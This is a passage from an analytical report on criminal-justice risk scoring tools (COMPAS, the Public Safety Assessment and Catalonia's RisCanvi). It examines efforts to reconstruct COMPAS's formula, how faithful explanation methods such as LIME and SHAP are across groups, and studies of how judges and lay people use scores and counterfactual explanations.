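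The data include the COMPAS scores but few of the answers behind them. Even after adding probation records from the county clerk, Rudin and colleagues could calculate only 4 of the 26 items used for the general score and 11 of the 26 used for the violence score. They had none of the items on work, education or substance abuse. Nobody outside the company and its customers can therefore rerun COMPAS on these defendants, which rules out the simplest test of an explanation.

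Researchers instead train a stand-in model. Some train it to imitate the COMPAS scores, but studies of explanation methods more often train it to predict who will reoffend. A model of the second kind has only the defendants in common with COMPAS, which is easy to miss because the same name is used for both. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) even calls the Broward records COMPAS's "training dataset", although those records describe people the tool had already scored.

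### An attempt to recover the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out the real formula from the scores. They got around the missing answers by looking only at the lowest scores at each age. In the guide's formula, only current age and age at first arrest reduce a score. The lowest possible score at any age therefore belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has no other risk factors. That person's two ages are equal, so the formula simplifies to a single weight times age. If the guide is right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line.

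They lay on a curve instead. For the general score, Rudin and colleagues approximated it with three segments:

$$f(\text{age}) = \begin{cases} -0.056\,\text{age} - 0.181 & \text{up to } 33.27\\ -0.033\,\text{age} - 0.961 & \text{from } 33.27 \text{ to } 49.82\\ -0.021\,\text{age} - 1.534 & \text{above } 49.82 \end{cases}$$

Ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, while ageing from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.21. The effect of age changes more sharply for the violence score, which falls by 0.205 per year up to the age of about 22, but by only 0.026 per year after about 48.

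This works only if the data contain someone with the lowest-risk answers at nearly every age. Rudin and colleagues could check that for criminal records, but not for the 22 items on work, education and substance abuse. If almost no 19-year-old in the data had steady work, for example, the lowest score at 19 would include points for unemployment, and the curve would overstate the effect of youth. They also had only 100 people for one curve and 92 for the other.

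They then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. The predictions were so poor that they concluded both scores depend only weakly on a person's record. That would be odd for a tool of this kind, and they listed other possible causes of the poor predictions, such as mistakes in the records, missing items, or a county office that counted past offences differently.

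### The vendor's reply

Two Northpointe researchers replied in the same journal, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. According to Northpointe, the formula in the guide was a "clearly informal description", and the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that age does enter the model in a curved form. Northpointe did not say so outright, nor did it defend the straight line. An earlier partial reconstruction by Stevenson and Slobogin, which Scaria and colleagues summarise, also found that age explained more of the variation in violence scores than any other factor.

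The exchange weakened the finding about criminal history. Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, the lowest scores rose more clearly with criminal involvement, and they accepted that cleaner records might reveal that the scores depend on it. Northpointe also noted that they had kept age at first arrest as an input throughout their check for leftover effects of age. Removing age from such a model changes little if age at first arrest carries much of the same information. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest by itself.

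The guide's formula is an explanation written by the company, which knows how the score is calculated. A defence lawyer who used the formula to work out how much a client's youth had added to the score would probably have got the wrong figure. The EU's Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", and an informal formula that leaves out the transformations would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

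Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low scores. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery and battery on police officers, had the lowest possible violence score, 1. Without the formula, they could not tell whether someone had entered the wrong data or COMPAS had worked as designed. They consider typing mistakes a serious danger in a questionnaire this long. If each entry had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 75 percent of questionnaires would contain a mistake. Only 26 items feed a given score, but at the same rate about 23 percent of people would have a mistake in one of those. That is still too many to leave unchecked. A defendant who sees only the answers cannot tell which are among the 26.

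### Conflicting explanations of the same scores

ProPublica and Rudin's team explained the same COMPAS scores but disagreed about the role of race. At ProPublica, Angwin and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, later offending, age and gender. They found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for any offence and 77 percent more likely to get one for violence. In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (now equivant) rejected the conclusion that the scores were biased.

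Rudin and colleagues reproduced the strong association with race but attributed it to how ProPublica had handled age. ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age bands and treated everyone in a band alike. If scores fall steeply within a band and Black defendants tend to be younger, part of the effect of age will appear to be an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score, then predicted the remainder with and without race. With their most accurate method, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are taken into account.

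ProPublica had defended its approach in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, saying it was looking for a link between race and high scores after controlling for other factors, not trying to predict anything. Such a link can exist even if the formula ignores race. The answers on work and education could produce one, but they are missing from the Broward data, so this cannot be checked there. Rudin and colleagues also mention a study by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that found, among models that closely approximate COMPAS, the ones that rely most and least on race. Faithful SHAP explanations of those models could therefore give race a large share in one and a small share in another.

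Explanation methods can also disagree about a single stand-in model, and missing data cannot account for that disagreement. In Carmichael and Scheirer's test, SHAP almost matched the true contributions on all four court and credit stand-ins, so LIME's error is roughly its distance from SHAP. That error varied widely, so the two methods would have given a defendant similar lists of reasons on one model and very different lists on another. Carmichael and Scheirer could tell that LIME was wrong only because they knew the models' true contributions in advance. A lawyer who got two conflicting lists for COMPAS would not have those contributions to check against, and so would have no way to choose between the lists. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that developers can also produce explanations that hide what a model uses.

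### Whether explanations fit some groups better than others

An explanation method may be faithful on average but less faithful for one group of defendants. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested for this on the Broward records and three other data sets. On each, they trained two stand-in models, a neural network and a logistic regression (which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability). The Broward models predicted reoffending from six variables. These did not include race, which the researchers used only to compare results.

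They explained each model in four ways. LIME and SHAP explained individual predictions. The other two methods replaced the whole model with a simpler one, either a short decision tree or a sum of separate curves, one per input. They used half the records to train the models, 30 percent to build the explanations and 10 percent to tune them. They used the last 10 percent, about 615 people in the court data, for testing.

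One of their measures of faithfulness was the share of people for whom the explanation gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the model. If *F* is this share for everyone and *F*ⱼ the share in group *j*, the shortfall of the worst-served group is

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

They also averaged the differences between all pairs of groups. Suppose an explanation agrees with the model for 96 percent of one group and 81 percent of another, and the first group makes up 60 percent of the people. Overall agreement is 90 percent, so the second group's shortfall is 9 points, but the difference between the groups is 15 points.

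The table gives the average difference between groups, in percentage points, for explanations of the neural networks.

| Data | People | Groups | LIME | Decision tree | Sum of curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | two sexes | 20.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | five racial groups | 12.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | two sexes | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
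| Reoffending in Broward County | 6,150 | two racial groups | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The paper reports a shortfall of up to 21 points for LIME on the law school data, but the largest shortfall on the court data was 0.9 points. When the model was a logistic regression, the racial groups in the court data differed by no more than 0.3 points under any method.

Even the 2.4-point gap may be mostly chance. Both measures count only the size of a gap, not its direction, so random variation pushes them above zero, and averaging over several runs does not cancel it out. With two groups of 300 people and a true agreement of 90 percent in both, chance alone would produce a difference of about 2 points on average. The court results are therefore weak evidence that explanations serve Black and white defendants differently. The gaps in the income and law school data are much too large to dismiss as chance.

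SHAP had no gaps, because its shares always add up to the model's output, whether or not they divide the credit correctly. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer inputs, as people often do to make one readable. They showed this on the intensive care data and saw similar trends in the other data sets. They also tried to repair LIME by giving extra weight to the cases it had got wrong. For the neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three data sets but not on the court data.

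Unequal errors matter most to an auditor who judges a model's fairness by reading its explanations. Let *b* be the share of a group that the model labels high-risk, and *e* the share that the explanation would label high-risk. For groups 1 and 0,

$$(e_1 - e_0) - (b_1 - b_0) = (e_1 - b_1) - (e_0 - b_0)$$

If the model labels 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other as high-risk, the difference is 20 points. An explanation that puts the shares at 45 and 33 percent reduces the difference by 8 points, to 12, so the model looks fairer than it is. On the court stand-ins, LIME and the two simpler models changed the difference by between 0.3 and 1.4 points.

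No judges or defendants took part. To estimate the practical harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer, using human accuracy figures from a study of a different task. The simulated decisions became less equal between men and women as the gaps grew. This result depends on the figures from the other task, and the researchers call for studies with real users.

### The case for readable models

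If explanations of a secret tool are this hard to check, courts could use one that needs no explaining. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, made an early case for this with records of 33,796 people released from prison in 1994. They built scoring systems that require only adding a few small whole numbers, and found them often as accurate as the best complex models. Rudin and colleagues give an even simpler example from Broward County, a rule that predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend the rule, but everyone can see that it treats 20-year-old men and women with no record differently, and can object.

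COMPAS's secrecy does not appear to come with extra accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its maximum accuracy at around 65 percent, about the same as that of guesses by people with no training in criminal justice. Scaria and colleagues describe an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which a model using only age and number of prior convictions did as well as COMPAS. Wang and colleagues compared models on 12 tasks, predicting six kinds of crime over six months and over two years. Complex models did not perform significantly better than readable ones on any task, and several readable models were more accurate than COMPAS.

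However, the comparison with COMPAS gave the new models an advantage. Wang and colleagues trained them on people from the same place as the test cases, and to predict the exact outcome they tested, a new charge that led to a conviction. COMPAS had neither benefit. They also found that models usually did worse when moved between Florida and Kentucky, so part of the improvement over COMPAS may come from local data rather than readability. The comparison between readable and complex models is a stronger argument for giving up complexity because both had the same data.

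Northpointe argues that COMPAS does more than predict. The company uses criminological theory to derive many scores for different purposes. A county that uses the questionnaire to choose treatment programmes could not replace it with two numbers. Rudin and colleagues reply that the theory has not made the risk scores more accurate, and that a needs assessment does not require a secret risk formula. Equivant also complained that the Dressel and Farid study lacked an independent sample for validation.

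The criminologist Shawn Bushway raised a different problem in his commentary on Rudin and colleagues. A score based only on past crimes leaves out any progress a person has made since, such as completing a re-entry programme. Rudin and colleagues would let the judge adjust for such progress, which they think is easier when the judge can see how many points each recorded factor is worth. No experiment described here tests whether judges make that adjustment well.

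Data errors can also affect scores from a readable formula. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander. A simple system has the advantage that anyone with the correct record can redo the sum, but this catches errors only if someone does it.

Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, conclude that opaque commercial tools should not be used in the justice system. They want a description of the method that judges and defendants can follow, and enough access for independent testers to check the developer's claims, but they don't insist on publishing the source code. They would also replace labels such as "high risk" with the probability of a specific event, because mock jurors who saw such labels greatly overestimated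 the chances.

### What carries over from a stand-in

Suppose the real tool gives 3 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to anyone without steady work, but the public data do not include employment. If 80 percent of the younger people and 20 percent of the older ones lack steady work, their average scores are 4.6 and 0.4. A stand-in that uses only age will add 4.2 points for being under 25, and a perfectly faithful explanation of the stand-in will show 4.2 instead of the true figure of 3. The explanation would also not show that work counted, so a 22-year-old wrongly recorded as unemployed would have no reason to check that entry.

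Rudin and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier attempts to explain COMPAS from the Broward data. Better explanation methods would not help, because these attempts explain the wrong model. Stand-in models that predict reoffending are even further from COMPAS, since they are not built to reproduce its score.

Results that follow from a method's mathematics do carry over to COMPAS. For example, SHAP's shares add up to the output of any model. A failure on a stand-in is also informative, because if LIME misdescribes a small model whose workings are known, that is a reason not to rely on it for a secret one without testing it there first. But the size of the failure depends on the model. On the same court data, the racial gap for LIME was 0.3 points with the logistic regression and 2.4 with the neural network. Northpointe describes COMPAS as a logistic regression with a few transformed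 variables, so the smaller figure is more relevant, though it is still only a guess at the gap for COMPAS.

According to Northpointe, every agency that uses COMPAS already has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring processes. If so, a corrections department could measure how each answer affects the score instead of guessing. It could take old questionnaires, change one answer at a time, recalculate the scores and compare the results with an explanation method's output. It could also tell someone in Loomis's position what the score would have been with 11 arrests instead of 12.

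## The Public Safety Assessment: judges shown counterfactual explanations

Anyone can change one answer in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and recalculate the score, which outsiders cannot do with the COMPAS questionnaire. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the whole formula, which researchers derived from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. Judges see the PSA's report shortly after an arrest, when they decide whether to release someone until trial and on what conditions. Dozens of US jurisdictions provide it, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

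### Nine inputs, three results and a local matrix

The tool estimates how likely a released person is to miss a court date, to be arrested for a new offence, and to be arrested for a new violent offence. An assessor looks up nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record. Race is not among them. Each fact adds a whole number of points. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points as follows.

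| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | | 2 | |
| Current offence is violent | | | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | | | 1 more |
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | | 1 |
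| Earlier violent convictions: one or two / three or more | | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | | |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |

The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6. For violence, the report shows only a flag, which appears if the total is four points or more.

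| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for missing court | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Points for a new arrest | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids agencies to alter the points. Assessors must use software because people make mistakes adding scores by hand. Every report must show the nine answers and the three results. A defence lawyer can therefore check both the inputs and the sum, whereas Loomis could check only the inputs.

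In each jurisdiction, local officials draw up a matrix that matches the scores to recommended release conditions, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in two counties. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls it the Release Conditions Matrix, and older documents call it the Decision-Making Framework. Some charges override the matrix. In New Jersey, the instructions recommend "no release" on a murder charge whatever the scores are, so no change to the defendant's criminal record would alter the recommendation (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*).

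### One defendant, scored by hand

A hypothetical 22-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has no pending charge and has never received a jail sentence.

On the scale for missing court, he gets 1 point for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and those 3 points convert to a score of 4. On the scale for a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, and those 4 points convert to a score of 3. On the violence scale he gets 1 point, which is too few for a flag.

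Suppose his county uses a matrix, also invented, that depends only on the higher of his two scores. It recommends release without conditions for a 1 or 2, a monthly phone call for a 3, a monthly visit for a 4, a visit every two weeks for a 5, and detention for a 6. His higher score is 4, so the matrix recommends a monthly visit. The table shows the effect of various single changes to his record.

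| Change | Missing court | New arrest | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Monthly visit |
| No missed court date | 2 | 3 | Monthly phone call |
| No earlier conviction | 3 | 3 | Monthly phone call |
| Aged 23 instead of 22 | 4 | 2 | Monthly visit |
| A felony conviction as well | 4 | 4 | Monthly visit |
| A missed court date from three years ago as well | 4 | 3 | Monthly visit |
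| A second recent missed court date | 5 | 4 | Visit every two weeks |
| A pending charge | 4 | 5 | Visit every two weeks |

The missed court date from three years ago adds a point but changes neither score. Being a year older would lower his new-arrest score from 3 to 2 but wouldn't change the recommendation, because his score for missing court is higher. Age accounts for half of his new-arrest points, so a lawyer who saw only those points might argue that he is about to turn 23, which is true but wouldn't help him. Showing that a clerk recorded the other missed court date by mistake would change the recommendation from a visit to a phone call.

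A counterfactual explanation therefore has to specify whether it explains a score or the recommendation. For the PSA, a computer can find every change to a record that would alter either one by trying all the possible records, without the sampling or line-fitting that made LIME unreliable, so if judges don't benefit from these explanations, poor faithfulness is not the reason.

### Eight judges think aloud

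Yacoby and colleagues wanted to know whether counterfactuals would help judges see how sensitive a recommendation was to small changes. For example, a judge who learned that an old felony conviction had changed the recommendation might ask what the felony was.

The researchers interviewed eight sitting judges, four from a Mountain state and four from a Southwestern one. The judges had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that use the PSA. The researchers took 500 real cases from a county in Iowa, selected men charged with non-violent offences, and gave them invented names, races and dates of birth. Each set of cases included two defendants who differed only in name and race.

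For each defendant, the judge saw the charge, the risk factors, the scores and a recommendation on a six-step scale from release without conditions to no release. After making a decision, the judge saw a list of single changes that would have made the recommendation less restrictive, a list of single changes that would have made it more restrictive, or both lists in separate boxes. The judge could then revise the decision. The judges thought aloud throughout. Each interview took about an hour and covered 4.4 cases on average.

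The first four judges read a short tutorial and answered comprehension questions, such as what the model would recommend if the defendant had one fewer conviction, but they still mistook the counterfactuals for new facts about the defendant. The researchers then gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use the information. For instance, if a defendant was 22 or 23, a judge could check how much the age limit mattered and adjust for it. Nearly all of these judges could explain correctly what a counterfactual was, but they made the same mistake when they looked at cases.

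The mistake caused the most confusion when one box listed changes towards leniency and the other listed changes towards strictness, since they could not both be true of the same man. "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" one judge asked. Several wanted to know what the hypothetical pending charge was for. The PSA adds the same points for any pending charge, but judges care a great deal whether it is for shoplifting or assault. In a real hearing, a judge could detain someone because of a conviction that exists only in the explanation, which Yacoby and colleagues think would probably violate due process.

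When the interviewers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions. One judge said the counterfactuals had only strengthened their belief that they were right. Another described two hypothetical situations in which the counterfactuals might be useful. If one small change moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would wonder what was wrong with the calculation and ask someone to explain it. In a hearing with lawyers present, the judge might also ask about the facts that had changed the result.

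### Why the judges set the explanations aside

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Law students learn to reason counterfactually about what a person could have done, such as whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. But a defendant's record is fixed by the time of the hearing, and a statement about a different record describes the tool rather than the person the judge has to assess.

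The account fits what the judges said, but the study could not test it because nobody without legal training did the same task. The display could also be the cause. The researchers tried only one display, and they suggest letting judges ask their own "what if" questions instead of showing them a list.

The judges may also have cared too little about the recommendation to want it explained. Most said they looked mainly at the charge and the risk factors, and one claimed never to look at the PSA in court. Yet some of the same judges also described deferring to it, for consistency or when the scores were very high or low. One believed judges had been asked to follow it, but a member of the research team who attended the training said the trainers had told judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

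Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges at four large criminal courts and found that they used risk scores more strategically, citing them selectively to justify punitive conditions that eased pressure from caseloads, the law or public scrutiny. A judge who uses scores this way has little reason to examine how easily the scores could have been different. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' worry that explanations mostly strengthen authority would apply here, although Esthappan studied scores, not explanations of them.

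All eight judges made the initial mistake, but eight is too few to show that almost all judges would. If 69 percent of judges would make it, all eight in a random group would still do so about one time in twenty. The researchers approached judges directly and through other participants, so the sample was not random. All eight were used to the PSA without explanations. What people say while deciding may also differ from what influences them. The defendants were invented, so the judges' answers had no real consequences, and there was no later behaviour to show whether they had decided well.

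Even so, the study came closer to real use than anything outsiders have done with COMPAS, because it tested real users on the real formula with a realistic matrix. It is good evidence that this display confuses judges, and that judges who answer a comprehension question correctly may still misread the explanation in a case.

### Lay people with SHAP and counterfactuals

Larger experiments can measure accuracy, but usually not with the people who use the tool in practice. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) recruited 738 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They kept the 559 who passed attention checks and gave usable answers. Each worker estimated how likely each of 30 defendants was to commit another crime before trial, on a scale from 0 to 10.

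The defendants came from the Broward County data. Their risk scores came from a stand-in model with six inputs, so the study tested neither COMPAS nor the PSA. One group saw only the defendants' profiles, a second also saw the score, and four more saw the score with an explanation. Two of these four groups got SHAP results as lists of inputs that raised or lowered the score. One got the complete list and the other got only the top input in each direction. The remaining two groups got three counterfactuals per defendant, which could change any of the six inputs for one group but only age, the number of earlier convictions and whether the current charge was a felony for the other. The researchers chose those three inputs because they thought the PSA's formula weighted them most, although the formula does not count whether the current charge is a felony.

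Accuracy was 1 minus the squared error of each estimate, averaged over cases. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. To compare groups, Ibrahim and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between unaided people and the model each kind of help covered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B}$$

*S*ₜ is the group's average accuracy, *S*_B is the average accuracy of people who saw only the profile, and *S*_R is the model's accuracy, which was 0.80.

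| Help in addition to the profile | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and complete SHAP lists | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and top SHAP inputs | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and counterfactuals on any input | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and counterfactuals on three inputs | 0.74 | 0.38 |

No explanation improved accuracy over the score alone, and every group did worse than the model. Without the score-only group, all four explanations would have looked helpful, because the groups that received them did better than the people who had only the profile.

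When the model's score was wrong, people who saw counterfactuals on any input did make better estimates than people who saw the score alone. But their accuracy over all cases was slightly lower, which suggests that they did worse when the score was right. They may simply have moved away from the score more often. The improvement was also one significant finding among four comparisons. If none of the explanations had any effect, four independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would still produce at least one significant finding about 19 percent of the time.

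Some of these lay participants used counterfactuals as Yacoby and colleagues had hoped judges would. One reported usually lowering the estimate for defendants who were close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. Others ignored the explanations, and one complained that they did not explain the model's actual score. This gives slight support to the idea that legal training makes counterfactuals harder to use. However, the displays and tasks also differed, and counterfactuals are easier to use when predicting a crime than when deciding whether to detain someone.

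### Explanations of bias in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) ran an online study of a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how biased an AI system was against an ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. The participants were 48 people living in the US, not selected for expertise, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They granted or denied parole to people whose profiles the researchers had built from the Broward records and balanced so that race and sex did not predict reoffending.

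Every participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent in all three conditions. To measure fairness, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, ignoring its direction, and did the same for men and women. The differences shrank from one condition to the next, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had made decisions fairer.

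The number of decisions offers a simpler reason. With 8 decisions, there are only 4 for each racial group, so a single mistake moves a group's accuracy by 25 points. If every decision has a probability *p* of being right regardless of race, and there are *m* decisions per group, the average difference is still roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The last column of the table gives exact values for *p* = 0.6, in percentage points.

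| Condition | Decisions | Difference by race | Difference by sex | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Unbiased people would have produced much the same decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and reported that the unequal numbers did not matter, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

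They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 percent when participants decided alone to 53 percent with recommendations and 63 percent with charts. The 45 percent is odd because half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who is right in more than half of the cases must also be right in more than half of their denials. Accuracy was 60 percent, so participants who rarely or never denied parole in their 8 cases may have pulled the 45 percent average down. If so, more decisions would raise the average even if nobody's judgement improved.

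The charts were also, in effect, placebo explanations, because the researchers had no access to the COMPAS model and produced the bias figures with a random-number generator. They also set the recommendations to be right exactly half the time. Even a solid improvement would have shown only that a warning about bias changes behaviour, not that accurate information about bias does. Participants followed the recommendations about as often with the charts as without them, and found the system harder to use with them.

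### The Dane County trial

The largest body of evidence on the PSA comes from real hearings, but it concerns the tool's report, not an explanation of it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, or must pay cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they received the PSA report in a randomly selected half of hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the assignment was based on case numbers, which a court employee gave out in order of arrival.

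*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA report shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, people with a new-arrest score of 5 got a signature bond in 45 percent of cases when the commissioner had the report and in 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But 28 percent of people in the group with reports were arrested again before their case ended, against 27 percent in the other group, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

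*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from the trial to test whether the report made decisions more accurate. Judges went against the tool's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the report and 24.5 percent with it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. Following the tool in every case would have produced more errors for missed court dates and violent offences, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have missed court or committed a violent offence.

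Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the lack of effect. The PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If the second estimate is right, even a perfect explanation could not have reduced new arrests by much. A trial of explanations would do better to measure something explanations can influence, such as how many wrong entries the court notices in a record.

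The Dane County trial cannot fill that gap, because no group received the scores without the inputs or with an added explanation of how the inputs were combined. One judge's experience hints that an explanation might have mattered. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes a judge who consulted the reports when reviewing bail later in a case. He paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how the tool calculated it, although the formula had been public for years and involves adding up at most five facts. The county extended the tool without waiting for the trial's results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the county would print a report for every eligible defendant in custody.

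Imai and colleagues analyse a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. These judges were much stricter than the tool. Among people whom the PSA would have released without bail, judges set cash bail for about 80 percent when they had no report and 72 percent when they had one. The report again moved decisions towards its recommendation, which in Utah meant more leniency.

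Imai and colleagues also propose a different kind of score that would account for how a person is likely to behave under each possible decision. It would distinguish people whom bail would prevent from being arrested again from those who would be arrested either way and those who would not be arrested either way. This resembles the separate predictions that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen asked for, and it may suit judges better than a hypothetical criminal record. The judges in Yacoby's study objected that the defendant's past could not have been different, but judges can still choose whether to set bail when they read the report. Imai and colleagues have worked out the statistical framework but have not built such a score for courts to use.

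## RisCanvi: a prison risk tool whose workings are partly known

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a risk tool called RisCanvi. The region has 9,583 inmates in 13 prisons (Castaño, 2026, *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%*). RisCanvi's formula is partly known, while that of COMPAS is secret and that of the PSA is fully public. The regional government introduced the tool in 2009 and had it designed for its own use, so no vendor can claim a trade secret. The code was not public when an auditor read it in 2023, but the auditor published one of the formulas, and journalists have rebuilt the tool from unpublished documents.

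### From an interview to a parole file

RisCanvi estimates five risks: that an inmate will harm themselves, be violent in prison, break the terms of a leave or sentence, reoffend, or reoffend violently. A short version, the screening, has 10 factors and gives a low or high result. The complete version has 43 factors and can also give a medium result. Inmates get the complete version if the screening gives a high result, if staff think it necessary, or if their offence was violent.

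AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that 750 psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators use the tool daily. They are supposed to interview each inmate every six months and enter the inmate's answers into the software. About a hundred of them, called validators, decide whether the resulting risk level fits the answers. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that most inmates went longer than six months between assessments.

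RisCanvi's results influence decisions about short leaves, transfers and parole. Prison treatment boards decide on leave and on how restrictive an inmate's regime is. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025) describes their work as highly discretionary, under a law that critics consider too vague about how to judge an inmate's progress. A judge who rules on parole receives a report from the prison team, and in Catalonia RisCanvi supplies part of that report, according to Pascual (2021).

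Staff rarely change the tool's result. Jordi Camps, head of the prison service's rehabilitation programme, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the tool's in at least 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an external audit, also reports changes in under 5 percent of cases and treats this as a sign that human oversight is missing. The figure alone can't show that, since validators may agree because the result is reasonable, because they do not check it, or because colleagues chose answers to produce the level they expected. Desmarais, in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, quotes Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, as saying that nobody measures how staff handle the tool's suggestions. Agreement doesn't necessarily harm inmates, since Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, finds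 the tool more lenient than prison officials.

Even when staff overrule the tool, its result can count against the inmate. Singh and Castillo cite reports that staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors quoted the original score to oppose release. AlgorithmWatch notes that appealing against the score itself would be very difficult because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act could help here.

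### What an inmate could learn from the formula

In April 2024 the newspaper *El Confidencial* published an account of how RisCanvi works. According to Journalismfund, which supports cross-border reporting, the journalists used technical details that nobody had disclosed before to recreate the algorithm and explain it to lay readers. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by a data company that worked with the prison administration, shows what such a formula looks like. For violence in prison, the screening adds up these points:

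| Fact about the inmate | Points |
|---|---|
| Convicted, not awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |

In the audit's example, a convicted inmate with a history of violence and no money scores 2. The cut-off for high risk is 5, so the tool rates the inmate as low risk.

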